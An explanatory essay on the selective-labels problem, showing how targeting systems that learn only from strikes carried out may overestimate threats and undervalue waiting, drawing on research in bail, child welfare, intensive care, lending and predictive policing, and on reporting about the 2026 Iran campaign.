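# Selective labels and targeting systems that learn only from strikes taken

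## What a record of strikes contains and what it leaves out

Selective labels are outcomes recorded only for cases in which someone made a particular decision. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Statisticians have studied the problem mostly in lending, criminal justice and medicine, but it also arises in war, where armed forces now use software that learns from past data to help choose targets. After an air force bombs a house, it can photograph the rubble but cannot find out what the people inside would have done if it had kept watching for another week or sent soldiers to arrest them.

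### From finding a target to assessing a strike

Armed forces describe targeting as a cycle. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published doctrines into four phases. Commanders set goals; staff identify and list targets and choose a means of attack; forces carry out the mission; analysts assess what it achieved. In practice the phases overlap, and the process moves back and forth between them.

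The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (2021) describes the American process in detail. Staff develop a candidate target, intelligence agencies check the evidence behind it, and staff then check that it still matters and that attacking it would comply with the law of war. They rank the targets that pass and send the ranking to the joint force commander, who approves all or part of it. Targets that turn up too late for the daily plan go through a faster sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Commanders also have options other than bombing. If an enemy is buying satellite pictures, the doctrine suggests, a commander at war may destroy the ground stations that receive them, while a commander who is not yet at war might get a third country to refuse the sale, or buy the pictures first. The non-strike alternatives are waiting and watching, capture, and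 any other measure short of a lethal strike.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for people who then decide. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish systems that describe (flagging relevant information), predict (forecasting troop movements) and recommend (nominating a target). They place current and near-future uses in every phase after goal-setting: drawing up and ranking target lists, tracking people during a mission, and helping with battle damage assessment, the military's estimate of what a strike did. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), published on the International Committee of the Red Cross's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, also places these systems mainly in planning, targeting and evaluation, before and after the moment of attack.

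The Air Force doctrine mentions several kinds of targeting data, including electronic target folders, aim points, estimates of harm to civilians, a joint targeting database, mission reports and video from the weapons. The strike record is the part of this data that concerns strikes carried out, including the evidence beforehand and the assessment afterwards. There is also some data on targets that miss the day's cut, because staff pass the cutoff back to the people who develop targets, but these entries tend not to show what happened later. Planners position sensors to assess the targets they mean to attack, so that they can decide quickly whether to strike again. The doctrine also includes instructions to keep watching for new targets and changes in the enemy's behavior, so an armed force does see something of the places it leaves alone. But this general watching does not by itself produce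 a record of, for example, what the occupants of a house that nobody struck on May 3 had done by June.

### Bail and the missing label

Engineers build a predictive model from past cases with recorded outcomes, called labels. In training, a computer adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. In evaluation, engineers compare the model's predictions with the labels of cases they kept out of training. Because both steps use labels, a gap in the labels can cause errors in the model and also keep the evaluation from detecting them.

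Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, gave the gap its name. Their leading example is bail. If a judge releases a defendant, the court finds out whether he comes back for his hearing. If the judge keeps him in jail, nobody ever learns whether he would have fled. The outcomes on file are therefore partly a product of the judges' own choices, and the released defendants are not a random sample of everyone arrested. (The same paper proposes a partial remedy, called contraction, which makes use of the fact that some judges release more people than others.)

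De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) state the problem formally in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. X is the recorded facts about a defendant, Y is whether he flees, and D = 1 means he was released. The court wants P(Y | X), the chance that a defendant with those recorded facts would flee. A model trained on the observed outcomes estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance that he would flee given that a judge had seen him and released him.

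Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge, who can also see them in court, releases the 60 who seem steady, and 6 of them flee. Of the 40 she detains, 16 would have fled. If all 100 were released, 22 percent would flee, but a model trained only on the released defendants learns a rate of 10 percent. The cases engineers set aside for testing also come from the released group, so the model passes despite this error.

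The judge's impression is unrecorded information, meaning that it influenced the human decision but is missing from the model's data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats it as a complication on top of the missing labels. When the decision-maker may have known more than the file shows, the paper derives only partial results, which narrow the range of possible answers but don't give a single one. To get exact results, it assumes that among people with the same file, outcomes were recorded as if at random.

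Complete files would not solve every problem either. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that in New Hampshire, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. If no judge ever releases a certain kind of defendant, the data don't show how such defendants behave when free, and a model can only extrapolate from people who differ from them. The data lack overlap, the condition that similar cases sometimes received one decision and sometimes the other.

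The harm this does varies between real datasets. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a label (whether the child later went into care outside the home) exists only if a call worker sent the case for investigation. A model trained on the investigated cases gave fairly low risk scores to the calls that workers would confidently have screened out, so it broadly agreed with the workers. The researchers then altered the data, keeping labels only for calls that workers were almost certain to investigate and treating all the rest as harmless and screened out. A model trained on the altered data did badly on the screened-out calls, and testing it only on labeled cases did not reveal the problem. Like strike records, and unlike bail data, the hotline data have labels only where the more intrusive decision was made.

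### Four potential outcomes, at most one of them seen

A potential outcome is what would follow from a given action in a given case, whether or not anyone took that action. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard notation, in which Y(d) is the outcome under decision d. The data contain only the outcome of the decision actually made. The paper is about courts, hospitals and welfare offices, but the notation also applies to targeting. Each case on a target list has a Y(strike), Y(wait), Y(capture) and Y(other), where Y might count attacks and civilian deaths over the next thirty days.

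| Case | Action taken | Y(strike) | Y(wait) | Y(capture) | Y(other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House A | Strike | seen | unseen | unseen | unseen |
| House B | Wait | unseen | seen, if anyone keeps watching | unseen | unseen |
| House C | Capture | unseen | unseen | seen, if anyone follows up | unseen |
| House D | Other | unseen | unseen | unseen | seen, if anyone follows up |

A strike record contains only rows like the one for House A. The table also oversimplifies waiting, since waiting a day is a different action from waiting a month, and many waits end in a strike. The notation also assumes that the outcome in one case does not depend on decisions about other cases, which is hard to believe of people in the same armed group, who may scatter when a bomb kills one of them.

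Bail has a much simpler table. A jailed defendant "definitionally cannot fail to appear", as Liu and colleagues put it, and has little opportunity to commit another crime, so Y(detain) can be filled in without data. Only Y(release) for the people the judge detained is missing. Lending is similar, because a loan the bank never made cannot go into default. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) uses loans and hiring to illustrate the standard form of the problem, in which outcomes are observed only for accepted applicants.

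If a commander withholds a strike, the man in the house may fire a rocket the next day, move to another town, surrender, or turn out to be a civilian. The outcome of a strike is also uncertain, since the bomb may miss, kill the neighbors or provoke reprisals. The record therefore lacks Y(wait), the outcome of waiting, for everyone struck, and Y(strike), the outcome of striking, for everyone spared. A commander choosing between the two needs the difference, Y(strike) − Y(wait), which no record can show for any individual case.

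Liu and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two everyday decisions. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to predict rain, because the umbrella does not affect the weather and is already known to be useful in rain. A physician deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how the patient would do with it and without it. A decision to strike is more like the physician's, whereas a bail decision is fairly close to the umbrella case, at least if the court cares only about flight.

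Whether a strike settles its own outcome depends on what one counts as the outcome. A destroyed rocket launcher fires no more rockets, so if the only question is whether this launcher will fire again, a successful strike seems to settle it just as detention does. But that would make the strike record less useful, like a bail file containing only jailed defendants. None of them fled, so a model could not learn from the file which of them would have fled if released. Whether the launcher will fire again is also a narrower question than the one the Air Force doctrine sets, under which a target matters only to the extent that it enables enemy capabilities and actions that commanders must affect to reach their objectives. The outcome then includes whether the enemy replaces the launcher next week, which the strike does not settle.

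The closest civilian parallel comes from intensive care. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. Nobody could know whether 1,429 of them would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors had withdrawn or limited life support or because the patients had another fatal complication. Earlier modelers often recorded such patients as not recovering. Shen and colleagues warn that a model trained this way largely learns when doctors stopped treatment. The military equivalent, by inference, would be to record a man's death as "threat removed" and then train a model on that entry as evidence that he had been a threat, so that the model learned whom commanders chose to strike.

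For each uncertain patient, Shen and colleagues had estimates of the chance of recovery from three to five experts, which could stand in for the missing outcome. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well still gave noticeably different probabilities for the others. The experts' estimates are guesses too, so they cannot establish which model was right. But the comparison shows that a good score on the known cases leaves much uncertain about the rest.

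### Identity, effect and aftermath

How much the gaps in a strike record matter depends on what engineers train the model to predict. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates outcomes that a decision can change from facts that it cannot. Whether a truck carries a rocket launcher is settled before anyone decides what to do about it, but whether the district is quiet a month later may depend on the decision. For targeting, it helps to divide the changeable outcomes into what a strike would do on impact and what would follow over the next weeks, because the two need different data.

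Selection does the least harm to predictions of identity. According to Guerdan and colleagues, selective labels and most related problems arise only where the decision affects the outcome; for fixed facts, the remaining concern is that the label may measure the fact badly. Analysts can label pictures of launchers without anyone bombing them. But selection is a problem again if the label depends on a check that happens only after a strike, such as a close look at the wreckage. Shen and colleagues describe the same problem in hospitals, where a triage decision determines whether a patient gets the test whose result would have served as the label. People are also harder to label than trucks. Blanchard and Bruun describe systems that flag a person as a potential target because his pattern of life correlates with those of other suspects. The label in that case is an earlier suspicion that may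 never have been checked.

The strike record is most useful for predicting the immediate effects of a strike, such as whether a given bomb would collapse a given building and how many bystanders it would kill. It contains Y(strike) for every target struck, as far as the damage assessment was correct. It lacks outcomes for the targets that commanders passed over, which probably differ from the ones they struck. Under the Air Force doctrine, staff estimate civilian harm in advance, may restrict the weapon or its delivery accordingly, and send strikes that raise serious concerns to higher headquarters for approval. A record built under such rules would include many isolated buildings and few crowded markets. A model can still estimate the effects of striking a crowded market, but it does so by extrapolating, as in the New Hampshire murder cases.

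Predicting the aftermath of a strike requires the most information. A model trained on strike records to forecast attacks in the following month learns how much violence follows strikes, but the records don't show how much there would have been without them. Predicting who is most dangerous does not solve this problem, because striking those people may not do the most good. Liu and colleagues describe a civilian case where a similar assumption failed. An American program required unemployed people to attend job services if a model predicted that they would stay on benefits for a long time. In 2003, Black and colleagues found that the predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Strikes may not follow the same pattern, but a record of strikes alone cannot show whether they do.

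A system that only identifies things can still lead to recommendations to strike if its users treat identification as sufficient. Liu and colleagues cite a formal result that prediction alone is adequate for choosing whom to act on exactly when some action improves the outcome for everyone, whatever their circumstances. In targeting, that would mean that striking a correctly identified launcher is always better than waiting. Commanders may have good reasons to believe this about some kinds of target, but it is a belief about the outcomes Y(strike) and Y(wait), and a model's accuracy at recognizing launchers is no evidence for it.

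## The case that learning from strikes leads to more strikes

Gaps in the strike record could lead a targeting system to recommend more strikes in three ways. A model may learn a high success rate from strikes that careful analysts had already vetted, then apply that rate to cases nobody has vetted. The record doesn't show the value of waiting, so the people who build or use the system have to assume one, and a low assumed value favors striking. If the system's recommendations determine which outcomes it is next trained on, retraining may preserve these errors. No single author makes the whole argument. The statistical work comes mostly from lending and policing, and critics of current targeting systems are mostly concerned with other failures.

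### Borrowing the success rate of vetted cases

In an invented example, an armed force has a list of 1,000 suspected rocket stores whose database entries are identical: the same type of building, the same traffic at night, the same phone activity. Its analysts also have information that never reaches the database, such as a trusted informant's report. They find strong corroboration for 400 sites, which the force strikes. Soldiers who search the wreckage find that 360 of these sites were real threats. Of the other 600 sites, 180 are real threats, but nobody in the force knows that.

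| Sites | Number | Real threats | True rate | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corroborated and struck | 400 | 360 | 90% | 90% |
| Not struck | 600 | 180 | 30% | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 540 | 54% | 90% |

A model trained on the strikes learns from 400 identical entries, 90 percent of them labeled "threat", so it assigns a 90 percent probability of threat to every site with that entry. If the force trusted the model and struck the other 600 sites, it would hit 420 that were no threat. As with the released defendants, testing the model on held-back cases would not reveal this error.

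The model has learned P(Y | X, struck), the probability of the outcome among sites that were struck, instead of P(Y | X), the probability among all sites with the same features. De-Arteaga and colleagues identified the same substitution in bail decisions. The model's 90 percent figure therefore depends as much on how analysts chose what to strike as on what rocket stores look like.

The model's error is large only when analysts can tell the sites apart using information that the model lacks, so better analysts make the problem worse. If their corroboration were worthless, struck and unstruck sites would contain the same share of threats, and the model would be right about both. If 80 percent of the unstruck sites were threats instead of 30 percent, the overall rate would be 84 percent and the overestimate would be small.

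A follow-up to the child-maltreatment study, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), used simulations to measure how much worse models perform when they learn outcomes only from cases that a human chose to investigate. The researchers scored the models against the true outcomes of all cases. Every method that learned from outcomes did worse than it had with complete labels. The only model that did no worse was trained to predict the humans' decisions, which are recorded for every case. These results support the general point that selection degrades a model, but they don't establish that its errors in war would favor strikes.

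In the military literature, the closest parallel to this part of the argument is a warning about biased data in Bruun and Bo's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025). They imagine a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers also use them heavily. They blame the designers' assumptions and unrepresentative data, and don't discuss missing outcomes. But selective labels could produce the same mistake without any such assumption. If analysts who know the district drop the migrant workers from the target list, most of the card users the force strikes will be fighters, and a model trained on those strikes will learn that prepaid cards are a strong sign of a fighter. Bruun and Bo also describe systems that fail to detect some of the civilians near a target, such as people in wheelchairs, who hardly appear in the training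 data. That would make a strike look less harmful to civilians than it is.

The rocket-store example depends on two conditions. First, the force can learn what a site was only by striking it, since labels made from photographs would also cover the 600 sites it did not strike. Second, the force lets the model's score replace corroboration. If commanders still asked for an informant's word before each strike, scores of 90 percent for all 1,000 sites would lead to few extra strikes.

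### The missing value of waiting

Now suppose the force keeps its analysts' checks and considers only the 400 corroborated sites, for which the 90 percent figure is correct. It still has to decide whether to strike them or wait. If a strike scores +1 when the site is a real threat and −3 when it is not, the average strike scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. If waiting scores zero, the force should strike all 400.

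But waiting may also stop a threat, since the crew might abandon the store or soldiers might get a chance to seize it. If waiting stops a real threat with probability 0.6, and each threat stopped scores +1, then waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 on average, slightly less than a strike. If the probability is 0.7, waiting is worth 0.63, slightly more than a strike. The two options are equal when the probability is two-thirds. Nobody waited at these 400 sites, so the strike record can't show whether the true probability is above or below that.

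This scoring favors waiting in one respect, because it deducts nothing for an attack that waiting fails to prevent. If it deducted one point for each such attack, waiting would have to stop five threats in six to match a strike. A commander might reasonably deduct more, which would change the break-even point, but the force would still need to know how often waiting works.

The record lacks a value for waiting, so people have to assume one, though often not deliberately. If software ranks sites by the expected result of a strike and has no entry for waiting, users who just work down the list are treating waiting as worth zero. The assumed value can also be too high. On the original scoring, a rule against striking at less than 95 percent certainty would mean assuming that waiting stops about 84 percent of threats. The gap in the record therefore does not by itself favor strikes, and the argument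 also requires evidence that real systems, or the people using them, undervalue waiting.

One reason to expect more strikes is that people tend to give more weight to things that come with numbers. HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from a think tank in The Hague, argues that numerical or data-driven considerations often outweigh humanitarian concerns in targeting. One of its examples is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a preset figure for civilian deaths used in judging whether an attack is proportionate. The note warns that the speed and scale of decision-support systems could make this imbalance worse. It doesn't discuss waiting, but waiting could plausibly be undervalued in the same way. If the screen shows a predicted success rate and death toll for the strike, but nothing for another week of surveillance, the surveillance is hard to argue for.

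The value of waiting hardly matters for the 600 uncorroborated sites. The model's 90 percent estimate implies that striking them would score +360 in total. The true score would be 180 − (3 × 420) = −1,080, so waiting would be far better even if it were worth nothing. Undervaluing waiting causes harm mainly in the well-vetted cases, where the model's estimate is correct and a strike looks like an easy decision.

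### Retraining on a system's own choices

Engineers usually retrain a model as new data come in, and the model's recommendations determine which new labels they collect. In this loop, overconfidence about strikes tends to correct itself. If the force followed the model, struck all 1,000 sites and honestly recorded what it found, the next model would learn the true rate of 54 percent. At that rate the average strike scores −0.84, so the system would advise against striking any of the sites. The correction comes only after 420 wrong strikes, and it depends on someone recording them as wrong.

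Mistaken beliefs about an action are harder to correct when nobody takes that action. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies models that engineers repeatedly refit to the newest data while the population reacts to the decisions, as when loan applicants change their behavior to qualify. Earlier work showed that, under certain mathematical conditions, this refitting settles on a stable model if every outcome is visible. According to Proposition 3.1 of the 2026 paper, if a lender sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts, a single round of refitting can miss the right model by the full width of the allowed range of models.

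The proof is a small example in which every applicant would repay. Nine in ten have a recorded feature x = −1, and one in ten has x = +1. The model has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and a maximum B. It gives each applicant the score θx, accepts anyone whose score is at least zero, and estimates the chance of repayment as σ(θx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the lender could see every outcome, refitting would minimize the average penalty for wrong predictions:

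0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ))

The slope of this expression is σ(θ) − 0.1. Since σ(θ) is at least one-half over the allowed range, the slope is positive, and the penalty is smallest at θ = 0. Every applicant then scores exactly zero, and the lender accepts them all.

Suppose instead that the lender sees only the people it accepts, and that it begins with any θ above zero. Applicants with x = −1 get negative scores, so the lender rejects all of them, and they make up nine in ten applicants. It then sees only people with x = +1, all of whom repaid. On these data the penalty is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which keeps falling as θ grows, so refitting raises θ to B. If B is 5, the model gives the rejected applicants a 0.7 percent chance of repaying, although all of them would repay. The lender rejects them again in the next round and collects the same kind of data, so θ stays at B. The model gives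 the accepted applicants a 99.3 percent chance of repaying, and they all do, so a test on the visible data finds almost no error.

Nobody in this example reacts to the model, so the missing labels are enough to cause the failure. The example is contrived, though, because the model has only one adjustable number and so cannot raise its estimate for one group without lowering it for the other. A more flexible model would not have to make this mistake, but the data would not rule it out.

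Valdrighi and colleagues then ran a more realistic lending simulation, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. A model refitted only on accepted applicants ended further from the stable model than one trained with their own method, which assumes the worst about missing labels. Another method, which reused data from earlier rounds, did almost no better than refitting on accepted applicants alone. If that carries over to strikes, keeping more records of past strikes would not help much.

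If accepting a case means striking it, the example in Proposition 3.1 describes a system that wrongly passes over nine real threats in ten and never gets the data that would reveal the mistake. The error persists, but it leads to too few strikes. To get too many strikes, we have to reverse the roles, which the paper doesn't do. Accepting a case then means waiting, and a good outcome means that waiting stopped the threat. A system that starts by underrating waiting in nine cases out of ten recommends strikes in all of those cases. Nobody learns that waiting would have worked, so the system recommends strikes in the next batch too. A record of strikes alone is worse, because it lacks even the one case in ten where somebody waited.

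The retraining part of the argument is therefore strongest as a claim about alternatives to striking. A force that follows an overconfident model and keeps honest records will discover that many of its targets were not threats, but not that it could have dealt with the real threats in another way.

### Runaway feedback in predictive policing

The best-known work on such feedback loops is about software that directs police patrols. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated one such program, PredPol, on drug crime in Oakland, California, and found that it repeatedly sent officers to the same neighborhoods. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) examines why.

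"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" models police records as an urn of red and black balls, with one color for each of two districts. Each day the precinct draws a ball, puts it back and sends its only officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn. When crime is equally common in both districts, the system never learns this. The long-run split of patrols is random, and its distribution depends only on how many balls of each color the urn held at the start. With one of each, every split is equally likely.

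The result is more extreme when the crime rates differ. If officers find a crime on 10 percent of visits to one district and 11 percent of visits to the other, patrols end up going entirely to the second with probability 1. This happens because the chance of adding a ball of a given color is proportional to the district's crime rate multiplied by its current number of balls. A district with slightly more crime gets more balls, so officers visit it more often and find more crime there. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with estimates for the two Oakland districts that had the most recorded incidents. Crime rates there would justify sending 56.7 percent of patrols to the busier district, but the simulation ended up sending all of them.

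Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the records regardless of where officers patrol. When Ensign and colleagues gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the error shrank but did not disappear. Filtering out some discovered crimes worked better. If a district gets 90 percent of the patrols, the department discards 90 percent of the crimes that officers discover there, which offsets the extra attention. With this change, the simulations came close to the true crime rates. The remedy relies on residents reporting crime at its true rate everywhere, an assumption the researchers doubted.

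*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore and found similar loops in traditional hot-spot policing, in which a department uses much simpler statistics to send officers to areas with high past crime. Predictive software was fairer and more accurate over the period, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse in the long run. In some of the simulations the bias led to over-policing of White neighborhoods, unlike in the Oakland study. These results suggest comparing a targeting system with the human planners it would assist, since they too look for new targets where they found old ones.

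Semsar and colleagues also review earlier replies. In 2018, Brantingham and colleagues reported a randomized trial in which human analysts picked the patrol areas on some days and an algorithm picked them on others. They found no significant racial difference in arrests between the two. The trial provides field evidence, but, as Semsar and colleagues note, it did not examine where patrols would concentrate after long use. Akpinar and colleagues, using synthetic data for Bogotá, found that victims' reports could mislead a model even without feedback from patrols, because the model predicted fewer hot spots in districts where people reported less crime.

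Evidence that such loops have run away in practice is limited. According to *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023), a survey of how people and recommendation systems influence each other, existing studies use data only to validate theoretical models of feedback. But *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) still lists the loop among the risks of mapping crime hot spots, on the grounds that arrests are a poor measure of offending.

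The urn model of policing also gives less support to the claim about more strikes than its reputation suggests. It sends out one officer a day, so the loop can move patrols between districts but cannot add any. Similarly, an air force with a fixed number of sorties might concentrate them in one valley without flying more. The total would rise only if commanders sent more aircraft because the count of confirmed threats was growing, which the model does not represent. Rocket attacks on the force's own bases would also weaken the loop, much as residents' reports do, because they enter the record regardless of where the force has been striking. A loop in war is still plausible. *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (2023) recounts that American commanders in Vietnam chose air targets partly by a computed regional security score. Bombing that lowered the score would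 have attracted more bombing.

Ashley Deeks, a legal scholar, has warned armed forces against a "portability trap", which is moving an algorithm from one social setting to another where it no longer fits. She points out that data on who counts as a threat in a foreign war will probably be tested less rigorously than courts test the evidence for a conviction. Her warning is about using criminal-justice algorithms in war, but it is also a reason to be careful when applying criticisms of those algorithms to military systems.

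### Systems built to produce targets

The argument applies to real wars only if people are inclined to drop their own checks or to treat waiting as worthless. Critics of the American campaign against Iran, which began in February 2026, give some reasons to think they are. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former American diplomatic official. Feldstein says that armed forces deploy current systems mainly for efficiency, "generating as many potential high-value military targets for strikes as possible". In his view, the systems don't address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory.

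Feldstein's complaint supports the claim about waiting, because if a force judges its software by the number of targets it produces, every alternative to a strike scores zero. But he does not mention missing labels or retraining, and his complaint would apply equally to a system that had never learned from a strike.

The figures O'Connor reports fit Feldstein's description. American and Israeli forces, with help from the Maven Smart System, a command platform that runs on Palantir software, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. By July the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, and in November Iran was still attacking American forces. So the strikes did not bring the result that American leaders wanted, but nobody observed whether patience would have done better.

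In the same article, Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, says the biggest risk is a failure to check the results afterwards. He argues that a force that doesn't assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations can't tell whether its tools help. Retraining corrects an overconfident model only if the force finds its mistaken strikes and labels them as mistakes, and Lewis's warning gives a reason to doubt that it will.

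Other critics worry about speed. In RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), Noah Sylvia, an AI specialist at the British defense think tank, says the faster tempo put commanders under "greater pressure to create targets more quickly". Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, explain how this could weaken human checks. The systems shorten the time for each decision, increase the number of decisions and present results in polished interfaces that hide where the data came from. People end up approving recommendations when they should be questioning the intelligence behind them. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that the friction these systems remove gives officers room to verify information and doubt it.

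They cite reports of about 5,000 targets engaged in 96 hours early in the campaign, or about one every 70 seconds. Many teams work at once, so this is not how long any one officer had for each target. But the pace makes it easier to believe that a force might stop asking for the kind of corroboration that made the 400 strikes in the invented example succeed.

Woodcock and Dorsey's main example is the bombing of a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab on the first day of the war, which killed more than 150 people, 120 of them children. They cite reporting that American intelligence staff knew parts of the target database for the area were out of date, and that someone had questioned the school's classification years earlier. A former analyst alleges that records went unreviewed for years despite a rule requiring a fresh check every three to five years. The Pentagon had not published its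 own findings by late November. If this account is right, the strike shows that human screening can fail when old intelligence moves quickly through a system. It is not evidence of selective labels, because an outdated database entry can lead to a strike on a school even if no model has learned from earlier strikes.

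## The case that the error can run the other way or hardly arise

An air force that tries a new kind of strike, sees it fail and never repeats it will not find out whether the failure was bad luck. If the first strike succeeds, the force will probably use that kind again, and later results will show whether the success was a fluke. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards wouldn't sit on a cold one either. They showed that a learner who repeats whatever has worked becomes biased against risky and novel options. In a system that learns only from strikes, this bias would lead to too few strikes.

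### Why a bad start lasts

A learner can form a biased estimate of an option just by trying it less often, without abandoning it completely. In an example from Denrell (2024), *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, an option's payoffs average exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. Over many such learners, the final estimate averages −0.14, and about 59 percent conclude that the option loses, even though each calculates its average correctly. This happens because later results dilute a lucky start, which is two of twelve observations, much more than an unlucky one, which is two of three.

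Denrell proves that the direction of this bias depends on the sampling rule, whatever the distribution of payoffs. Learners who sample more after good results underestimate the option on average, and learners who sample more after bad results overestimate it. Air forces plausibly do both, since they may stop using kinds of strike that disappoint but also hit the same target again when the first bomb fails. Suppose each bomb has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target, and the force bombs every target until it succeeds. The success rate across all bombs is 50 percent, but an engineer who calculates a rate for each target and averages those rates gets 69 percent, because a target that took five bombs counts no more than one that took a single bomb.

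The bias fades as results accumulate, so it should matter little for strikes that a force carries out hundreds of times, and more for new weapons and unusual targets. In the simulations reported in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, it appeared when learners gave heavy weight to recent results or nearly always chose whatever looked best. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* adds that it also depends on whether learners can take precautions and whether they see what the other option would have brought. An air force can often take precautions, such as changing the bomb or the hour before it tries again after a failed strike.

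People can be slow to return to an option for reasons other than missing feedback. In an experiment in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, people who saw results only for the option they chose picked the better one 44 percent of the time when the neglected option had been improving, and 67 percent of the time when the change went the other way. When people saw results for both options, the gap shrank from 23 percentage points to 12.

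The hot stove effect also biases a force against any option it can drop, including restraint. A commander who spares a man and then loses soldiers to him may never hold back again.

### When analysts record failures as successes

A system can learn to avoid a type of strike only from failures it observes. In a hypothetical example, a system tries each type once and keeps using it only while its recorded success rate is at least 50 percent. Of 1,000 types that truly succeed 60 percent of the time, 400 fail at the first attempt, and the system wrongly drops them. If it applies the rule after every strike, it eventually drops a total of 667, because even good types can have early failures. Of 1,000 types that succeed only 40 percent of the time, 400 succeed at the first attempt, but the system keeps using these and eventually drops them all.

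Now suppose analysts record half of all failures as successes. The good types appear to succeed 80 percent of the time, so the system drops only 200 of them after the first strike. The poor types appear to succeed 70 percent of the time, and the system keeps most of them permanently.

| True success rate | Records | Apparent success rate | Dropped after one strike, per 1,000 | Dropped eventually, per 1,000 |
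|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Honest | 60% | 400 | 667 |
| 60% | Half of failures recorded as successes | 80% | 200 | 250 |
| 40% | Honest | 40% | 600 | 1,000 |
| 40% | Half of failures recorded as successes | 70% | 300 | 429 |

With truthful records, the system's only lasting mistakes are giving up good types. False records lead it to give up fewer good types but also to keep 571 poor ones. Denrell and March describe a similar trade-off, in which learners who adapt slowly or remember unreliably reject fewer good options but stay longer with bad ones.

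An error rate below one-half can have the same effect. If analysts record more than one failure in six as a success, a type that actually succeeds 40 percent of the time appears to succeed more than half the time, and the system keeps some such types for good. If analysts lost half of the failures instead of misrecording them, such types would appear to succeed 57 percent of the time, and the system would eventually drop 750 of every 1,000 and keep the rest. So the hot stove effect supports the case that the system makes too few strikes only if the force finds and records its failures, which Larry Lewis doubts.

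### Apple tasting

Computer scientists study one-sided feedback as the apple tasting problem. A learner receives apples one at a time and eats or discards each. Eating a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by eating it.

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long first studied the problem, and Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate their main method. It starts from a learner designed to see every label, which over T apples would eat at most M₊ rotten ones and discard at most M₋ good ones. Whenever that learner would eat an apple, the new learner eats it. Whenever it would discard one, the new learner eats it anyway with probability √(M₋/T). The expected number of mistakes is then at most

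M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

With 10,000 apples and M₋ = 4, the learner tastes 2 percent of the apples it would otherwise discard, or at most about 200. It has up to four errors of rejection to discover, and at that rate it discards about 50 good apples for each discovery, so it loses up to about 200 good apples. As the number of apples grows, the learner has to act against its own judgment in a smaller share of cases but a larger number of them. With a million apples, it tastes 0.2 percent of those it would otherwise discard, which can be as many as 2,000.

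Some problems are easier. Raman and colleagues prove that if one of the rules the learner is considering fits the data perfectly, the unavoidable number of mistakes over T rounds stays constant, grows with √T or grows in proportion to T, depending on the problem. Suppose there are unlimited kinds of apple. If exactly one kind is bad, the learner can eat everything until it meets that kind, and make only one mistake. If exactly one kind is good, the number of mistakes grows with √T. By analogy, a force that is right to strike nearly every kind of target it considers will find the exceptions by striking, but a force that is right to strike almost none of them would have to strike many harmless places to find the kind it should strike.

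A learner still has to taste apples, even with a more sophisticated procedure. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that a learner can do without random choices, though with a somewhat weaker guarantee on its mistakes. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner see all the cases in advance and choose their order, as targeting staff partly can. This adds a fourth possibility, in which mistakes grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases. But the problem with one good kind of apple stays about as hard as before under the paper's theorem.

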